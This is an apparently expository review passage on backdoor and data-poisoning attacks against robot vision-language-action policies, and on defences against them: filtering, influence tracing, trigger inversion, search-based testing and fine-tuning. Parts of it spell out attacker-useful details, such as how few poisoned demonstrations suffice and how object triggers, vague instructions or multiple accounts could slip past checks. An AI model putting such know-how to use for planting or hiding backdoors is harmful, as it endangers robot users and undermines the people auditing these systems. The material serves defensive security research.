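Natural and planted cues can look the same in a trained network. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats. A hat on another animal then pushed the classifier toward "cat". They found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on unaltered data label the picture "tennis ball". They argue that no method can separate triggers from ordinary features without assumptions about the data or the attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor in image classifiers.

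In practice, users encounter an accidental cue more often than a planted trigger. A camera angle or tablecloth may appear in every demonstration of a task and in the user's workplace. If someone moves the camera or changes the cloth, the robot visibly fails. A planted trigger can appear in as few as 1% of the demonstrations, as in the attack by Huang and colleagues, and it is absent when the user tests the robot. To expose the backdoor, the tester has to add the right object, and new backgrounds won't help unless one of them contains it.

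Planted triggers can also carry information that natural cues don't. In the invented table above, the cup is redundant because the instruction already determines the action. In GoBA's poisoned data, the instruction alone doesn't determine the action, so training rewards the policy for using the toxic-label box as a cue.

Kalra and colleagues tested an attack that falls between these cases. They took recordings of a simulated racing car and added a small red patch to 5% of the images in which the driver was accelerating (2.3% of all images), leaving the actions unchanged. Although the patch was as redundant as the cup, the trained policy accelerated in 96% of images with the patch, compared with 31% for a policy trained without it. When the patch was absent, the two policies had nearly the same average score (839 and 841). A cue can therefore control a policy's actions even when it is rare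 and unnecessary, at least when it is a bright patch that always looks the same.

### Would the same remedies work on a backdoor?

None of the papers on contrastive decoding, data composition or scrubbing tests a planted trigger, and no other study appears to have tried these methods on a backdoored robot policy. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, suggests using methods against spurious correlations to defend against backdoors as well, and notes that few studies have made the connection. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) took this approach with language models. For robots, the designs of the attacks and remedies give some indication of whether the remedies would work.

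Scrubbing would probably miss GoBA's backdoor. It suppresses visual features that a classifier can use to predict the task label, and the box is equally common with every label.

Contrastive decoding erases the target object and leaves the trigger in the image. If the trigger controls the policy almost completely, the predictions with and without the target will be nearly the same, and the correction will do little. For example, if the attacker's action has a probability of 98% with the target in view and 99% without it, the formula with $\alpha=1$ lowers the 98% only to about 96%. The method is more likely to work against a weak backdoor, where the target still influences the policy when the trigger is present.

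New data would have to show the robot doing its proper task with the trigger in view, much as the third object broke the link between bag and camera. That is easy for a user who knows the trigger, but anyone else would have to add many objects and hope that one was close enough to it. GoBA's policies mostly ignored a packet of the wrong size. Repainting a poisoned dataset might help the attacker, because if the software changes the lighting and background but keeps the box and the attacker's movement, the policy learns to respond to the box in more conditions. In the floor-patch attack on the wheeled robot, varying the patch during training nearly doubled the attack's success rate.

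The most promising approach is to remove whatever the task doesn't need, since this doesn't require knowing the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of it on their screw-sorting arm. Their software marks the objects that matter to the task, uses the policy's attention to find suspicious regions elsewhere in the image, and erases those regions before the policy sees them. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded in one of five rollouts, but the arm completed its task in all five, so it may have recovered from a drop. Five rollouts are very few, and the trigger lay well away from the work, where this defense is strongest, since it would not erase a marking on the screw itself.

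## Can poisoned demonstrations be filtered out before training?

Filtering would probably catch crude poisoning, but no published study appears to have tested a filter on demonstrations that contain a physical trigger. Standard filters did badly in the closest tests, which used simulated robots and vehicles. Filtering also can't help a user who downloads a finished checkpoint.

### What developers check now

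Developers of robot policies check their data for mistakes rather than deliberate tampering. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes two such checks. In the first, software draws the robot as it should look given the recorded joint angles, finds the real robot in the video, and discards the recording if the two overlap too little. In the second, software removes black, corrupted or blurred frames and long stretches in which nothing moves. GoBA's demonstrations, in which the arm ignores the instruction and fetches a box, would pass both checks because they are clear recordings of an arm moving normally.

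Instructions are often of lower quality than the video. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes one dataset with only 104 different instructions for 39,350 demonstrations, and crowd-sourced recordings with labels such as "lerobot_test" and "Test run". The MolmoAct2 team had a vision-language model write new instructions based on sample frames and the old instructions. This doubled the total number of different instructions to 146,485.

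Relabeling might stop GoBA by accident. The attack depends on pairing the soup instruction with a movement toward the box. If the vision-language model changed the instruction to "move the box to the right", the instruction would match the movement, and the policy could tell the two behaviors apart by the words alone. But the model is also given the old instruction and might repeat it, and no one seems to have tested relabeling on poisoned data.

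### Three recordings among 320

In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (July 2026), Bühler and Schutera measured how few poisoned demonstrations it takes to disable a small open VLA model on a low-cost SO-101 arm. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. The researchers trained three policies, each on 320 clean demonstrations plus zero, one or three poisoned ones, for injection rates of 0%, 0.3% and 0.9%. The trigger was the word "!Imperio" in the instruction, and the poisoned demonstrations paired it with a single fixed pose.

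| Poisoned demonstrations | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned demonstrations, the arm locked into the fixed pose and failed all 90 triggered rollouts. This happened wherever the trigger word appeared in the instruction, although it had always come first in training. With one poisoned demonstration, the arm still moved much as usual but rarely finished the task. This result is harder to interpret because the trigger word alone roughly halved the unpoisoned policy's success rate. The researchers also trained only one policy per condition, so some of the further drop could come from differences between training runs.

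Bühler and Schutera argue that open robotics relies on trust. The community dataset of LeRobot, the platform they used, held 481 datasets with about 22,900 demonstrations, and nothing guarantees that contributors are honest. An attacker would have to add about 230 demonstrations to reach an injection rate of 1%, and could make them without a robot by editing existing recordings. Bühler and Schutera did not test whether the attack works at that scale or whether anybody would notice such an upload. They also cite research on language models in which the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew. If the same holds for robot policies, far fewer than 230 demonstrations might be enough.

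Anyone who can upload a recording with an odd word can also upload one with an odd object. The success rates for word triggers may not carry over to objects, because a word is identical every time, while an object's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. The word-triggered behavior, holding one pose, is also much easier to learn than fetching something. But the word-triggered recordings would be easy to filter out, since each has a strange word in its instruction and shows a frozen image for its whole length, which a check for motionless stretches should catch. A demonstration with an object trigger can have ordinary text and movement, so it could pass these checks.

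### Looking for outliers

Two standard filters for poisoned data, both from 2018, were designed for classifiers. Both begin by training a network on the suspect data and recording the feature vector that a late layer produces for each example. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that a poisoned network may give a marked stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign the same label, but for different reasons, so their features should differ.

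*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) turns this difference into a score. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out the procedure. For each label, the software computes the average feature vector $\hat R$ and subtracts it from the vector $R(x_i)$ of every example. It then finds the direction $v$ in which the remainders vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies along that direction:

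$$s_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The user discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains on the rest. With image classifiers, this often removed every poisoned example, and the error rate on triggered images came within 1% of a clean network's.

Activation clustering compresses the feature vectors to a few dimensions and splits the examples of each label into two groups, one of which should contain the poisoned ones. However, the algorithm always returns two groups, even for clean data, as *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes. The user needs another measure, such as how well separated the groups are, to decide whether the split indicates poisoning.

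Both methods work only if the poisoned examples stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones whose features were close to those of normal images. In most of the tests, the filter found none of the poisoned images, even though it was given the class to search and could flag 135 images.

Poison is also harder to detect at a small injection rate. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples lies at a distance $\Delta$ from the rest, it adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. Suppose clean data has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in its most variable direction and hardly varies in the trigger's direction. The filter then picks out the trigger's direction only if $\Delta$ is more than about $3.3\sigma$ at an injection rate of 10%, or $10\sigma$ at 1%. Clean robot data varies a great deal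 because the arm and the objects move throughout every demonstration.

Few studies have tested filters directly on control data, and none of those described here trained a robot arm to imitate demonstrations from camera images. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the data for three simulated robots and a simulated car, whose policies learned from recorded actions and rewards. They measured how well the two filters picked out the poisoned examples using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The averages for the four tasks were 0.12, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.34, compared with 0.18 for flagging every example.

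Both filters also failed in *Stop-and-Go* (2020), which mixed 800 triggered samples with 80,000 genuine ones to train a policy that controls a car's speed in congested traffic. The separation score for the two clusters was nearly the same for the poisoned data (0.75) as for the clean data (0.74). *TrojanTO* (2025) found both filters largely ineffective on transformer models that control simulated robots.

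These results may be too pessimistic for an attack like GoBA. Under each instruction, only about one demonstration in ten shows the arm going to the box, so a filter that compared whole movements might find them easily. Filtering would be harder with pooled data, where many instructions have only a few demonstrations each and a legitimate but unusual way of doing a task also looks like an outlier.

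Newer filters do much better on other kinds of data. Across 19 poisoned image and text datasets, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports catching an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples while discarding 5.4% of the clean ones. Three older filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poisoned examples.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained network would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to work out which demonstrations make a robot succeed or fail.

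They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it several times, and give each rollout $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Then they take each action $a'$ that the robot chose in a situation $s'$ and estimate how much each demonstrated moment $(s,a)$ contributed to that choice:

$$\Psi_a=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$$

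The last factor is the gradient of the training penalty $\ell$ for the demonstrated moment. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training penalty, and its inverse (with the minus sign) converts that gradient into a shift of the trained weights. The first factor gives the effect of this shift on the probability of the robot's action. A positive $\Psi_a$ means the demonstrated moment made the action more likely.

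The score of a whole demonstration $\xi$ adds up these contributions over $m$ rollouts of $T$ steps each:

$$\hat\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a$$

Agia and colleagues score each demonstration by its effect on the policy's actions. The score rises if training on the demonstration made the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and falls if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely. The user removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trains again. Agia and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the average of this score over all possible rollouts equals the rate at which the policy's expected return changes as the demonstration is given more weight in training. For real networks they use approximations, such as compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and the calculation still takes about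 as much computation as training the policy.

They tested CUPID on a real arm that had to pull a book from a shelf. If nothing lay on top of the book, the arm could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, the arm had to pull upward to keep that book from falling. The 120 demonstrations contained a misleading coincidence:

| Situation | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
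| Nothing on top (horizontal pull) | 60 | 0 |
| Book on top (vertical pull) | 20 | 40 |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull, and every test used a white background. The policy succeeded in only 11 of 25 rollouts (44%) because it often pulled horizontally and dropped the upper book. CUPID traced these failures to the horizontal pulls recorded against white. After the researchers filtered out half the data, a new policy trained on the rest succeeded in 21 of 25 rollouts (84%). The white background still appeared in the images, but it predicted the movement less well.

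Other filters did not identify the cause of the failures. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish images of failed rollouts from successful ones, and it seems to have associated failure with the upper book, which was present whenever the robot failed. Filters that select for smooth, predictable demonstrations kept the horizontal pulls, which were the more uniform of the two movements.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the rollouts with a small validation set of demonstrations that show the desired behavior. They compute a gradient for every moment in the training and validation sets, scale each to length 1, and write it as $g$. The score of a training moment is its best match:

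$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in D_{\text{val}}} g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a)$$

The method takes the maximum because reaching, grasping and placing are different skills, and averaging over all of them would obscure a good match with one. It then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the best-scoring demonstrations whole. Choosing single moments instead produced too many grasps and too little of everything else.

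In simulation, researchers mixed 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations of putting a Coke can in a bin and used ten successful ones for validation. Successful demonstrations made up 55.4% of the data before filtering and 99.4% after. A policy trained on the filtered data succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. On a real arm grasping a banana, the rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

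### The bad behavior has to appear first

CUPID could trace the effect of the white background because every test rollout had one. Another experiment shows how much its results depend on the test conditions. A robot had to get a box under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed it sliding the box, and the rest showed it lifting the box into place. Before testing, Agia and colleagues changed the weight distribution inside the box, which the camera couldn't see. The policy always slid the box and always failed. From 25 failures, CUPID identified the sliding demonstrations as the problem, and the retrained policies succeeded 84–88% of the time. If the researchers had tested only with the original weight distribution, sliding would presumably have worked and CUPID would have scored those demonstrations well.

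CUPID scores each demonstration by its estimated effect on the robot's performance in rollouts. A user who doesn't know about the trigger would probably run those rollouts without the trigger object in view. The backdoored robot then does its job, so there are no failures to trace to the poisoned demonstrations, and their scores should be near zero. Clean demonstrations that made the robot a little clumsy would score lower, so the user would discard them first.

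A validation set recorded without the trigger in view has the same gap, and scores based on it might even favor the poisoned demonstrations. In one experiment, Lee, Min and colleagues looked for data that would help a robot pick up and place a banana, but all the candidates showed other objects, such as a peach or a mango. The half that their method chose led to a success rate of 93.3%. This is useful when data is scarce, but it also means that a competent demonstration with the wrong object, like those in GoBA, can score well.

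Poisoned demonstrations might still leave a faint trace in the gradients. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy normally on data with 1% poison, the clean and poisoned gradients pointed in conflicting directions in 68% of their comparisons, although the average cosine was only −0.10. A gradient-based score might therefore rank poisoned demonstrations slightly below clean ones even if the trigger never appears. Normal variation between demonstrations could easily hide such a small difference, and neither influence method's paper reports tests on backdoors.

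Influence functions seem more useful after an incident. Once a robot has fetched the wrong object a few times, a user can use them to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to those rollouts and look for the ones that caused the behavior.

### Does the movement fit the instruction?

Checking whether each demonstration matches its instruction doesn't require knowing the trigger or having a trained policy. Anyone who read the instructions in GoBA's data and watched the videos would see that the poisoned demonstrations don't match, but checking hundreds of thousands of demonstrations this way is difficult.

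Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, automate the comparison. Their software turns each demonstration into several vectors, one for each camera and one for the record of joint positions and actions. For each of these sources, it estimates which task the demonstration shows by looking at the labels of the 30 most similar demonstrations and at the average vector of every task. It then combines the estimates:

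$$\log p(y\mid i)\ \propto\ \sum_{m} r_{i,m}\log p_m(y\mid i),\qquad r_{i,m}=1-\frac{\text{entropy of }p_m(\cdot\mid i)}{\log C}$$

Here $p_m(y\mid i)$ is source $m$'s estimate of the probability that demonstration $i$ shows task $y$, and $C$ is the number of tasks. The weight $r_{i,m}$ is close to 1 if the source assigns nearly all the probability to one task and close to 0 if it spreads the probability almost evenly across tasks. The software flags a demonstration if the most probable task is not the one in the demonstration's instruction.

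To test this, the researchers gave 30% of the demonstrations a wrong label. On LIBERO's long tasks, when the mislabeled demonstrations resembled another task, the software rated the mislabeled one as more suspicious in 99% of random pairs of one mislabeled and one correctly labeled demonstration. On 2,980 real-robot demonstrations the figure was 99.9%, and the software suggested the right label for 97.9% of the mislabeled demonstrations it caught.

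A mislabeled demonstration shows another task on the list, so its neighbors reveal the right label. GoBA's poisoned demonstrations instead show the robot moving the box, a task that isn't on the list. In the joint record, a poisoned demonstration would look most like the other poisoned ones, whose labels are spread over all ten tasks. The joint record is the only source that shows the wrong movement, but it would then point to no clear label and get almost no weight. Meanwhile, the camera images might still match the soup scene and confirm the soup label. However, Holk and colleagues suggest also flagging demonstrations as noisy when a source points to no clear label, and that rule might catch the poison.

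A vision-language model can check the video without a list of tasks, but it can miss small differences. *I-FailSense* (2025) describes failures in which the robot competently does the wrong task as particularly hard to detect, such as lifting a red block when the instruction names a blue one. Carrying off a box instead of opening a drawer should be much easier to spot. An attacker could make the mismatch harder to spot by choosing a vague instruction that fits both behaviors, such as "tidy the table".

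Checking actions against instructions would not catch poisoned demonstrations in which every action is correct. Kalra and colleagues poisoned racing data in this way, so that the policy learned to accelerate when it saw a red patch. The average score fell from 833 to −4,732 when the attacker showed the patch at up to 100 moments in a drive, chosen because the policy was very sure that it should do something other than accelerate. Showing the patch at 100 random moments lowered the score only to 795. To do the same with a real object, an attacker would need recordings in which the object was present whenever the robot made a particular correct movement.

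### What a good filter leaves behind

Consider an invented example. A dataset has 500 clean demonstrations and 56 poisoned ones, for an injection rate of about 10%. A filter catches 50 of the poisoned demonstrations and wrongly discards 25 clean ones. That is a good result by the standards above, but the injection rate is still

$$\frac{6}{475+6}\approx 1.2\%$$

Whether this is enough to implant a trigger depends on what the attacker wants. The nearest evidence for an object trigger comes from the version of GoBA that Huang and colleagues rebuilt with 1% poison. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites:

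| Model | Failed its task without the object | Failed its task with the object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 30.9% | 94.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 18.5% | 79.5% |
| $\pi_0$ | 10.2% | 73.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10.6% | 73.9% |

The object raised the failure rate by more than 60 percentage points in every model, although the robot seldom completed the attacker's task. Zhou and colleagues found a weaker effect at 1%, with a failure rate of 56.9%. So 1.2% is probably enough for an attacker who wants the robot to fail, and not enough for one who needs it to carry out a whole plan reliably. (The attack that Huang and colleagues designed themselves did far better with 1%, but it required control of the training.)

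Simple actions need even fewer altered demonstrations. One or two out of 500 were enough for DropVLA's red circle to work as a trigger. A filter would have to catch more than 98% of the 56 poisoned demonstrations to leave fewer than one. On images and text, *TraceGuard* catches about that share of poisoned samples on average. At its average rates, one poisoned demonstration would remain among some 470 clean ones.

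The filter in this example flagged 75 demonstrations, 50 of which are poisoned. If those 50 came from the same contributor, the user can also discard everything else that person uploaded, including the six poisoned demonstrations that the filter missed. This works only if the dataset records who contributed each demonstration, and an attacker could get around it by using several accounts.

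## Can testers find the trigger in a finished policy?

Testers can find a trigger if they happen to try the right object, but they have no reliable way to work out which object to try. No published method appears to have recovered a planted trigger object from a camera-driven manipulation policy. Existing search methods work on image classifiers and simulated game-playing agents, and they depend on conditions that a robot arm mostly doesn't meet.

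### Why ordinary testing misses it

An ordinary evaluation measures how often the policy completes its tasks, so it checks only the first of the two conditions for a backdoor. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained two agents to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. One had a backdoor that made it walk into the lava whenever the lava squares formed a cross. Over 1,000 episodes without the cross, both agents scored about 95%. More episodes without the cross would have made that figure more precise but would not have exposed the backdoor.

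A tester can do better by adding objects to the scene. Suppose that a share $p$ of the objects the tester might pick are triggers, and that a trigger works whenever it is in view. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen objects all cause no misbehavior is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

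If 300 objects cause no misbehavior, probably fewer than about 1% of such objects are triggers, but an attacker needs only one. If a catalog of 10,000 objects contains a single trigger, a tester who draws 300 of them has a 3% chance of including it. A tester who began by thinking there was a 50% chance of such a backdoor should still think there is a 49% chance after 300 harmless results.

Real triggers also fail some of the time. The blue cube made a real arm open its gripper in 20% of attempts, so a tester would need 14 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. With few poisoned demonstrations, GoBA's trigger worked only in some tasks, so the tester would have to repeat the trials for each task. Testing 300 objects in ten tasks, with 14 rollouts per object in each task, would take 42,000 rollouts, or a month of nonstop testing at one minute each. Even then, the tester's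 object might be the wrong size to set off the backdoor. A catalog of extra objects would also miss triggers like those of An and colleagues, who used familiar things in an unusual state, such as an upside-down cup.

Testers don't always need the exact trigger object. A policy trained on one cookie wrapper with a busy design often responded to another. Users who have the training data can also start with the much shorter list of objects that appear in it, but users who downloaded only a checkpoint can't.

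### Working backward from the output

Trigger inversion uses the network itself to search for the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues developed the standard version for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's target label, so a small change to an arbitrary image is enough to produce that label, while other labels normally require a large change.

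For each label $t$, the software searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel of an image $x$:

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

It adjusts both to minimize

$$\ell\big(t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network $f$ gives the altered images the label $t$. The second term penalizes large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The tester needs the weights and some clean images, but no example of the trigger.

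This produces one mask size $s_t$ for every label. The tester then looks for a label whose mask is unusually small, using an anomaly index:

$$\frac{\lvert s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)\rvert}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}\big(\lvert s-\operatorname{median}(s)\rvert\big)}$$

An index above 2 counts as suspicious. In one backdoored traffic-sign network, the median mask size was 64, the mask size for the attacker's label was 16, and the index was 3.7.

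### Why inversion doesn't carry over to robots

Neural Cleanse depends on comparing labels, and a robot policy has no short list of them. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers, each from one of 256 bins, which allows about $7\times10^{16}$ different movements, and $\pi_0$ generates continuous values. A tester could examine only the gripper command, which some attacks target, but that leaves just two labels, open and closed. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) proves that the anomaly index is always 0.67 when there are two labels, because both mask sizes are equally far from their median and the distances cancel to leave $1/1.4826$. Neural Cleanse would therefore clear every such model, whether or not it had a backdoor.

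Inversion also needs a fixed target output. As *TMT* points out, a triggered VLA policy may produce different outputs in different states or at different moments. With GoBA, the movement the attacker wants depends on where the box is and whether the gripper already holds it. Inversion can fail on untargeted attacks even when there are only a few possible actions. *TrojDRL* (2019) tested Neural Cleanse on agents that play the Atari game Breakout. The method found a pattern close to the real trigger when the attack forced one particular action. For an untargeted attack, it produced a different pattern for each of the game's four actions and did not find the trigger.

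The damage may also take many steps to appear. A movement that is a few millimeters off looks harmless until the gripper misses the object, so a search that scores each output separately could overlook the error.

Neural Cleanse searches for a small, flat patch at fixed pixels, on the assumption that an attacker wants a small trigger. A mug can fill much of a wrist camera's image and still be inconspicuous, because mugs are common. A search for object triggers would have to vary the shape, surface, size and position of a three-dimensional object. Lee and colleagues ran part of such a search, but only against untampered policies.

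*TrojanWorld* (2026) adapted Neural Cleanse to continuous actions and tested it on an agent that controls a simulated finger, with a physical trigger in the scene. The defense searched for the trigger and then filtered the agent's input. The main measure of the attack's effect was 50.3% without the defense and 50.4% with it. The search and the filter were tested together, so the result doesn't show which of them failed.

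The closest work on the components of VLA models is *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which inverts triggers in models that match images with text. It searches for internal features, rather than pixels, that produce the attacker's result. In one attack scenario with CLIP, a widely used model of this type, it caught 91.7% of the backdoored models, and 87.3% of the models it flagged were backdoored. Checks took under six minutes on average. The paper suggests that features are harder to recover from SigLIP, the family of image encoders that both OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ use. Even successfully inverting the encoder would miss any backdoor in the rest of the policy.

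### Provoking the policy

Testers can also run the policy in a simulator and look for inputs that make it fail. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for two-player games between simulated ants or humanoids. The trigger in these games is a sequence of movements by the opponent that makes the backdoored player collapse or otherwise lose.

Guo and colleagues train a probing agent to play the opponent, and reward it whenever the player under test does badly. The probing agent moves for $N$ steps (40 for ants and 10 for humanoids) and then stands still for another $M=50$ while the software adds up the player's losses:

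$$R_{\text{sum}}=-\sum_{t=N}^{N+M}R_T(t)$$

$R_T(t)$ is the tested player's reward at step $t$. The waiting period matters because a triggered player may take dozens of steps to fail visibly. For ants, a sequence counts as a trigger if $R_{\text{sum}}$ is an extreme outlier, and for humanoids it counts if the player falls.

The researchers tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. The search depends on the starting conditions, so they repeated it with different random seeds. A single seed led to a trigger in at least 11.6% of cases for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At the 11.6% rate, a tester would need about 25 independent seeds for a 95% chance of success. By combining many seeds, the researchers identified every backdoored agent with no false alarms. A search usually found something within 1,000 training rounds, which took about two and a half hours on one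 graphics card.

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replace the probing agent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of opponent moves. The software sometimes tries a random move and otherwise tries one close to the most damaging move so far. It then updates the value of each move $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

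$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t^{(-)}+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t^{(-)}$ is the tested policy's loss at that step, and $\gamma$ gives later losses less weight. Because of the maximum, a move gets a high value if even one continuation of it does serious damage. The tester needs a simulator but not the policy's weights.

The table shows the share of 500 seeds that led to at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes. In the wireless tasks, the policy controls a simulated phone network, and the trigger is a pattern of signals from one device.

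| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Wireless, backdoor activates easily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless, activates moderately often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless, activates rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulation steps per trigger for the humanoid and 384 for the ant, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean models. The ant is an easy case, since random moves worked about as well as PolicyCleanse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers.

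The researchers also ran tests on Atari games, where the trigger is a small patch in the image. The software divides each frame into 49 squares, paints over them one at a time and checks whether the policy changes its action. For a checkerboard trigger, the software found the right square in 60 of the 64 usable frames. But the researchers had put the trigger into a tenth of the frames themselves. The method can locate a trigger that is already in view, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger object has no frames that contain it.

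Tree search is hard to use on a VLA model mainly because it needs partial successes to guide it. A tester could score task failures or contact with the wrong object, but these scores would guide the search only if an object that almost matches the trigger also made the robot perform somewhat worse. This might not happen with a trigger as specific as An and colleagues' inverted cup, and a guided search would then do little better than random guessing. Computing time is a smaller problem, since OpenVLA would take about 14 hours to run 1,000 episodes of 300 steps at six predictions per second.

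### Testing VLA models with objects

Researchers have searched for dangerous object placements with VLA models, though they weren't looking for backdoors. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on LIBERO. They recorded the gripper's path during a normal rollout and placed a hazard, such as a knife, where the arm would travel or grasp. If nothing unsafe happened, they moved the hazard toward the gripper's closest approach and tried again, up to ten times. This produced the target unsafe behavior in 64.9% of rollouts with OpenVLA and 95.5% with $\pi_{0.5}$. On a real Franka arm, the rate was above 80%, with ten trials per task.

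These were ordinary weaknesses in untampered models. In some scenes, all six models went for the hazard and completed almost none of their tasks. A tester who sees a robot pick up the wrong object therefore can't conclude that someone planted the behavior. The method also adjusts only the position of an object the tester has already chosen, so it could help with a trigger that works only in certain places but wouldn't identify which object is the trigger.

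*RedPhys* (2026) offers a broader testing platform that covers areas including manipulation and grasping. It currently tests vision-language systems whose answers can guide physical actions, and it looks for functional failures. Neither project reports searching for a planted trigger.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are backdoors no practical test can detect. Its first theorem covers testers who can run a classifier but not inspect its weights. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography requires the same assumption. If it holds, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find an input on which the original and altered versions differ.

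The construction uses digital signatures. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Producing a valid signature requires the attacker's secret key. A tester who can see the weights may find the signature checker, but still can't use it to produce a working trigger.

A second theorem covers testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's single hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure but chooses "random" numbers that have a hidden structure. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues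 prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They leave open whether these backdoors can survive further training.

Neither theorem shows that an ordinary poisoned robot policy is undetectable. Both concern classifiers, and the second concerns networks much simpler than a VLA model. Both also require an attacker who controls the model or its random numbers. A checkpoint publisher has that control, but a dataset contributor doesn't, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably can't meet their stronger standard. Their triggers are also small, exact changes to an input, calculated with a secret key, unlike a physical trigger such as a red mug, which anyone can put on a table.

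Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can learn the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger under certain conditions. The result applies when the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

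In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the trigger depended on a secret property of a list of 16 numbers. When only one secret position mattered, the attacker's models recognized triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, both were about 50% accurate, which is chance level.

GoBA's poisoned demonstrations come close to the case Kaneko describes. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists, and it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or optimize the trigger against a secret. The defender also needs labeled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. A tester who has tried 300 harmless objects has no such examples, so this approach becomes useful only after the robot has misbehaved.

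## Does further training or pruning remove the behavior?

Further training on clean demonstrations weakens some backdoors, but it has not reliably removed them from VLA models. Pruning has mostly either left the backdoor working or ruined the policy. Many people who download a checkpoint train it further on their own data, and they may hope this also removes any backdoor the publisher planted.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

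Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations gives no training signal to remove a backdoor, because the demonstrations never show the trigger. A policy that grabs a box with a toxic label whenever it appears gets the same loss on this data as an otherwise identical policy that ignores the box. Fine-tuning can still disturb the backdoor as a side effect of changing the weights, and enough change should eventually damage it.

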